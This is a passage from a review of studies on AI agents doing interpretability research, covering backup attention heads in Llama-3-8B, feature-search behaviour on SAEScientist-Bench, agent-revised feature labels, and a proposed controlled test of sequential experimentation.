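A variant of HyVE could measure the value of designing tests in sequence by having the agent write three hypotheses and three tests immediately after the observation, run all the tests together, and then choose the best-supported hypothesis. The agent would run as many tests as in the full version but could not learn from one before designing the next. Removing the validation stage would not measure this, because HyVE intervenes only during validation. The change would remove every intervention, and a worse score might mean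 only that interventions are useful regardless of when they are chosen.

### A backup head found on the second attempt

The paper also applied HyVE to ten components of Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model, that previous work had linked to adding three numbers. People rated eight of the ten descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 as correct, compared with six for GPT-5.4 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a component's output resembled the answer, Gemini often treated the component as the cause of the answer.

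The agent's study of one component, head 16.1, is an example of sequential reasoning. The agent saw that the head attends mostly to the third number and guessed that it was the main component carrying that number to the end of the prompt. But ablating it did not lower the model's accuracy. The agent then proposed that head 16.1 is a backup that matters only when heads 15.3 and 15.31 are missing, and a joint ablation supported this. The paper's researchers had found the same pattern in their own experiments.

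| Heads ablated | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 16.1 | no drop |
| 15.31 | 98.0% |
| 15.3 | 74.7% |
| 15.3 and 15.31 | 41.4% |
| 15.3, 15.31 and 16.1 | 12.1% |

The failed prediction led the agent to the right experiment, but a fixed set of experiments would have included it too. Ten components form 10 singles, 45 pairs and 120 triples, so a program could test every group of up to three with 175 ablations. On the 99 prompts in the researchers' own experiments, that would take 17,325 runs. The set is this small only because earlier researchers had narrowed the search to ten components. There would be far more triples among all the heads of a large model, so the agent's guess would save many more experiments.

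The benchmark's circuits average about two components, and the largest has ten, so a program could ablate every combination of components in any of them. They are therefore a poor test of whether running experiments in sequence helps find backup components, although an agent can still benefit from choosing its prompts based on earlier results.

### How often agents go back to searching

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (September 2026) recorded how ten agents searched a dictionary of 131,072 features for the model Gemma-2-9B-IT. In each task, the agent had to find the one feature that best represents a given concept, such as Portuguese text, cats or tax filing. Each agent attempted all 20 tasks three times.

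An agent could send up to 64 texts of its own in one request and ask either which features responded most strongly to them or how strongly particular candidates responded. It then submitted one feature. Tan and colleagues scored this feature on how prominently it responded to the concept compared with the rest of the dictionary, how well it separated texts about the concept from similar texts, and how strongly it pushed the model's output towards the concept when they amplified it, a test called steering.

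The table shows how often each agent returned to searching for new candidates after testing some directly. The overall score is the average of the three measures. Features chosen by experts had an overall score of 85.6.

| Agent | Overall score | Investigations with a return to searching | Requests per investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 16.7% | 4.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 61.7% | 8.9 |
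| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0 | 36.7% | 6.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 75.0% | 8.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.6 | 20.0% | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.6 | 88.3% | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 | 65.0% | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.3 | 25.0% | 4.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.3 | 13.3% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.3 | 63.3% | 8.1 |

Across all ten agents, there is practically no relationship between how often an agent went back and its overall score (the rank correlation is about −0.05). Kimi K3 had the highest score and rarely went back, but GLM-5.2 went back even less often and came ninth. Gemini 3.8 Flash went back most often and came sixth.

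Even a clear correlation would have been hard to interpret. The agents differ in many ways besides how they search, and an agent may go back because its first candidates were poor, which would make returning a sign of difficulty. The return rate also leaves out other sequential choices, since an agent that never goes back still chooses which candidates to test after seeing the first search results. To measure the effect of returning, researchers would have to forbid it in a random half of the investigations and compare the scores.

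Individual investigations show that a well-chosen test can be valuable, but that more tests do not always help. Claude Opus 5 found a feature that responded at a strength of 32.9 to a sentence about a pet cat, then tested it on words that only contain the letters "cat". The feature responded more strongly, at 44.0, to "Copycat killer", so the agent rejected it in favour of the feature the experts had chosen. An agent could have listed this test before seeing any results, since a detector for the letters "cat" is an obvious alternative to a detector for the animal.

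On the Portuguese task, the same agent wrote one passage in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The feature it submitted responded more strongly to the English version (4.5) than to the Portuguese one (3.8), so the agent had run the right experiment but misread the result. In 57 of its 60 investigations, it came across the feature the experts had chosen, but it submitted a different one in 32 of them. Some of those alternatives may have been good, but the agent seldom scored low because it had failed to find the experts' feature.

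The agents did worst on steering, where the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts' features scored 57.8. On separating texts, the best score was 92.9, close to the experts' 98.9. During the search, the agents could measure activations but could not steer the model, so they had to guess a feature's causal effect from the texts that activated it. More rounds of the same measurements could improve the guess only indirectly. A single round of steering on the last few candidates would have measured the effect directly.

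### Revised labels and first attempts

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) compared one-shot labels for features with labels that an agent had revised. To produce the one-shot label, a language model read the texts that activated a feature most strongly and described what they had in common. The agent then used the same model to write texts that should and should not activate the feature, measured the feature's response, and revised the label up to four times. The study ranked the original label and the revisions using seven measures, including how well another model could use the label to predict which texts activate the feature.

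| Model writing the labels | One-shot label ranked best | A revised label ranked best | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.6% | 63.5% | 1,600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 79.2% | 300 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.7% | 83.3% | 60 |

The agent's advantage is smaller than it looks, because up to four revised labels are compared with a single original. If all five labels were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revised label would score highest 80% of the time by chance. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that figure, and GPT-4o mini's original labels won more often than expected by chance. The chance level is probably below 80%, because revisions of the same label tend to be similar. If all four were nearly identical, it would be closer to 50%. The win rates alone therefore can't show how much the revisions improved the labels.

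The same seven measures also guided the revisions. An agent that rewrites a label to improve its weakest scores may succeed without describing the feature better. Comparing the labels on new texts with a different measure would be fairer.

The two methods also used different amounts of compute. In a sample of 26 features with GPT-4o mini, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured the following averages per feature.

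| | One-shot label | Revised labels |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the language model | 1 | 13 |
| Tokens | 727 | 16,867 |
| Time | 7.4 seconds | 176.3 seconds |
| Cost | $0.0002 | $0.0061 |

Revision uses only 13 calls, but a one-shot system could use 13 as well. It could write several independent labels from the same examples and keep the one that ranked best on the seven measures. If this did as well as revision, the gain from revision would come from having more candidates to choose from.

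Some of the improvements look real. The one-shot label for one feature mentioned expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, while the revised labels correctly described the feature as responding to informal French. It is unclear whether this correction required new experiments. Rereading the original examples might have been enough, and a fixed set of tests that included several languages would have revealed the mistake.

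Another part of the study shows what a fixed battery can find. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando wrote 100 prompts for each of 16 elements of Python code, such as comments and import statements. They recorded the activity of all 4,096 neurons in one layer of a small transformer and used a statistical test to pick out the neurons most specific to each element. Other researchers had spent about a day analysing the same model by hand and found four neurons in that layer that help it close quotation marks.

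The battery found two of the four neurons in under two minutes. It missed one that responds to both single and double quotation marks, because the categories separated the two and the neuron did not stand out in either. A broader category for any quoted text would probably have found it. The fourth neuron's role depended on a quantity that the battery did not record. Recording a neuron's activity does not prove that it causes anything, but the result suggests that the choice of categories and measurements can matter more than the number of rounds.

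### Designing a fair test

None of these four studies holds the number of experiments constant while varying the number of rounds. To measure what running experiments in sequence adds, researchers would need circuits that no language model has seen and whose answers they know. Using the method behind the HyVE benchmark, they could write new programs and compile them into transformers, keeping both private until the test was over. The circuits should have dozens of components, and some should have backups at more than one stage, so that a program cannot test every combination. Some components should also have unexpected roles. A version of the system that received no results would show how much a model could guess.

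The same language model would then explain each circuit under several conditions. The total of 600 interventions is illustrative.

| Condition | Who chooses the experiments | Rounds | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No results | nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Standard battery | people, before the test | 1 | 600 |
| One round | the model | 1 | 600 |
| Two rounds | the model | 2 | 600 in total |
| Five rounds | the model | 5 | 600 in total |
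| Unlimited rounds | the model | up to 600 | 600 in total |

Comparing the standard battery with the model's single round would show whether the model chooses better experiments than people do. Comparing one round with two, five and unlimited rounds would show what the model gains by seeing results before choosing its next experiments. In theory, the second round often brings most of the saving, but later rounds might matter more for role questions if the results keep suggesting new explanations.

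Researchers should count each altered run on one prompt as one intervention. If they counted tool calls instead, hundreds of runs made in a single call could count as one intervention. The systems would also need equal access to measurements that involve no intervention, such as attention weights, and the same tools for making them.

A system with five rounds gets five chances to think, so every condition should also have the same limit on generated tokens. The one-round system could use its tokens to plan the battery and reread the results. As a further check, researchers could give all the results from a five-round investigation to a fresh copy of the model at once. If the copy explained the circuit equally well, the benefit of the five rounds would come from the choice of experiments. If it did worse, working through the results in stages would have helped the model interpret them.

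Each system should be scored on its predictions rather than on how closely its wording matches a reference answer. After the investigation, each system would predict the outcomes of interventions it had not run, on new prompts that included cases where plausible rival explanations disagree. The researchers would then run those interventions and count the correct predictions. This would reward an agent for testing its explanation widely and would not penalise an accurate description for using unfamiliar terms.

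The test would also have to be large enough to detect a modest difference. Suppose two rounds give the right explanation for 10% of components where one round fails, and one round gives it for 5% where two rounds fail. Detecting this five-point advantage with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 470 components. If the figures were 15% and 5%, about 155 would be enough. A test on the HyVE benchmark, which has 163 components, could therefore detect a ten-point difference but would probably miss a five-point one. Explanations of components in the same circuit tend to be right or wrong together, so the test would need somewhat more components than these estimates.
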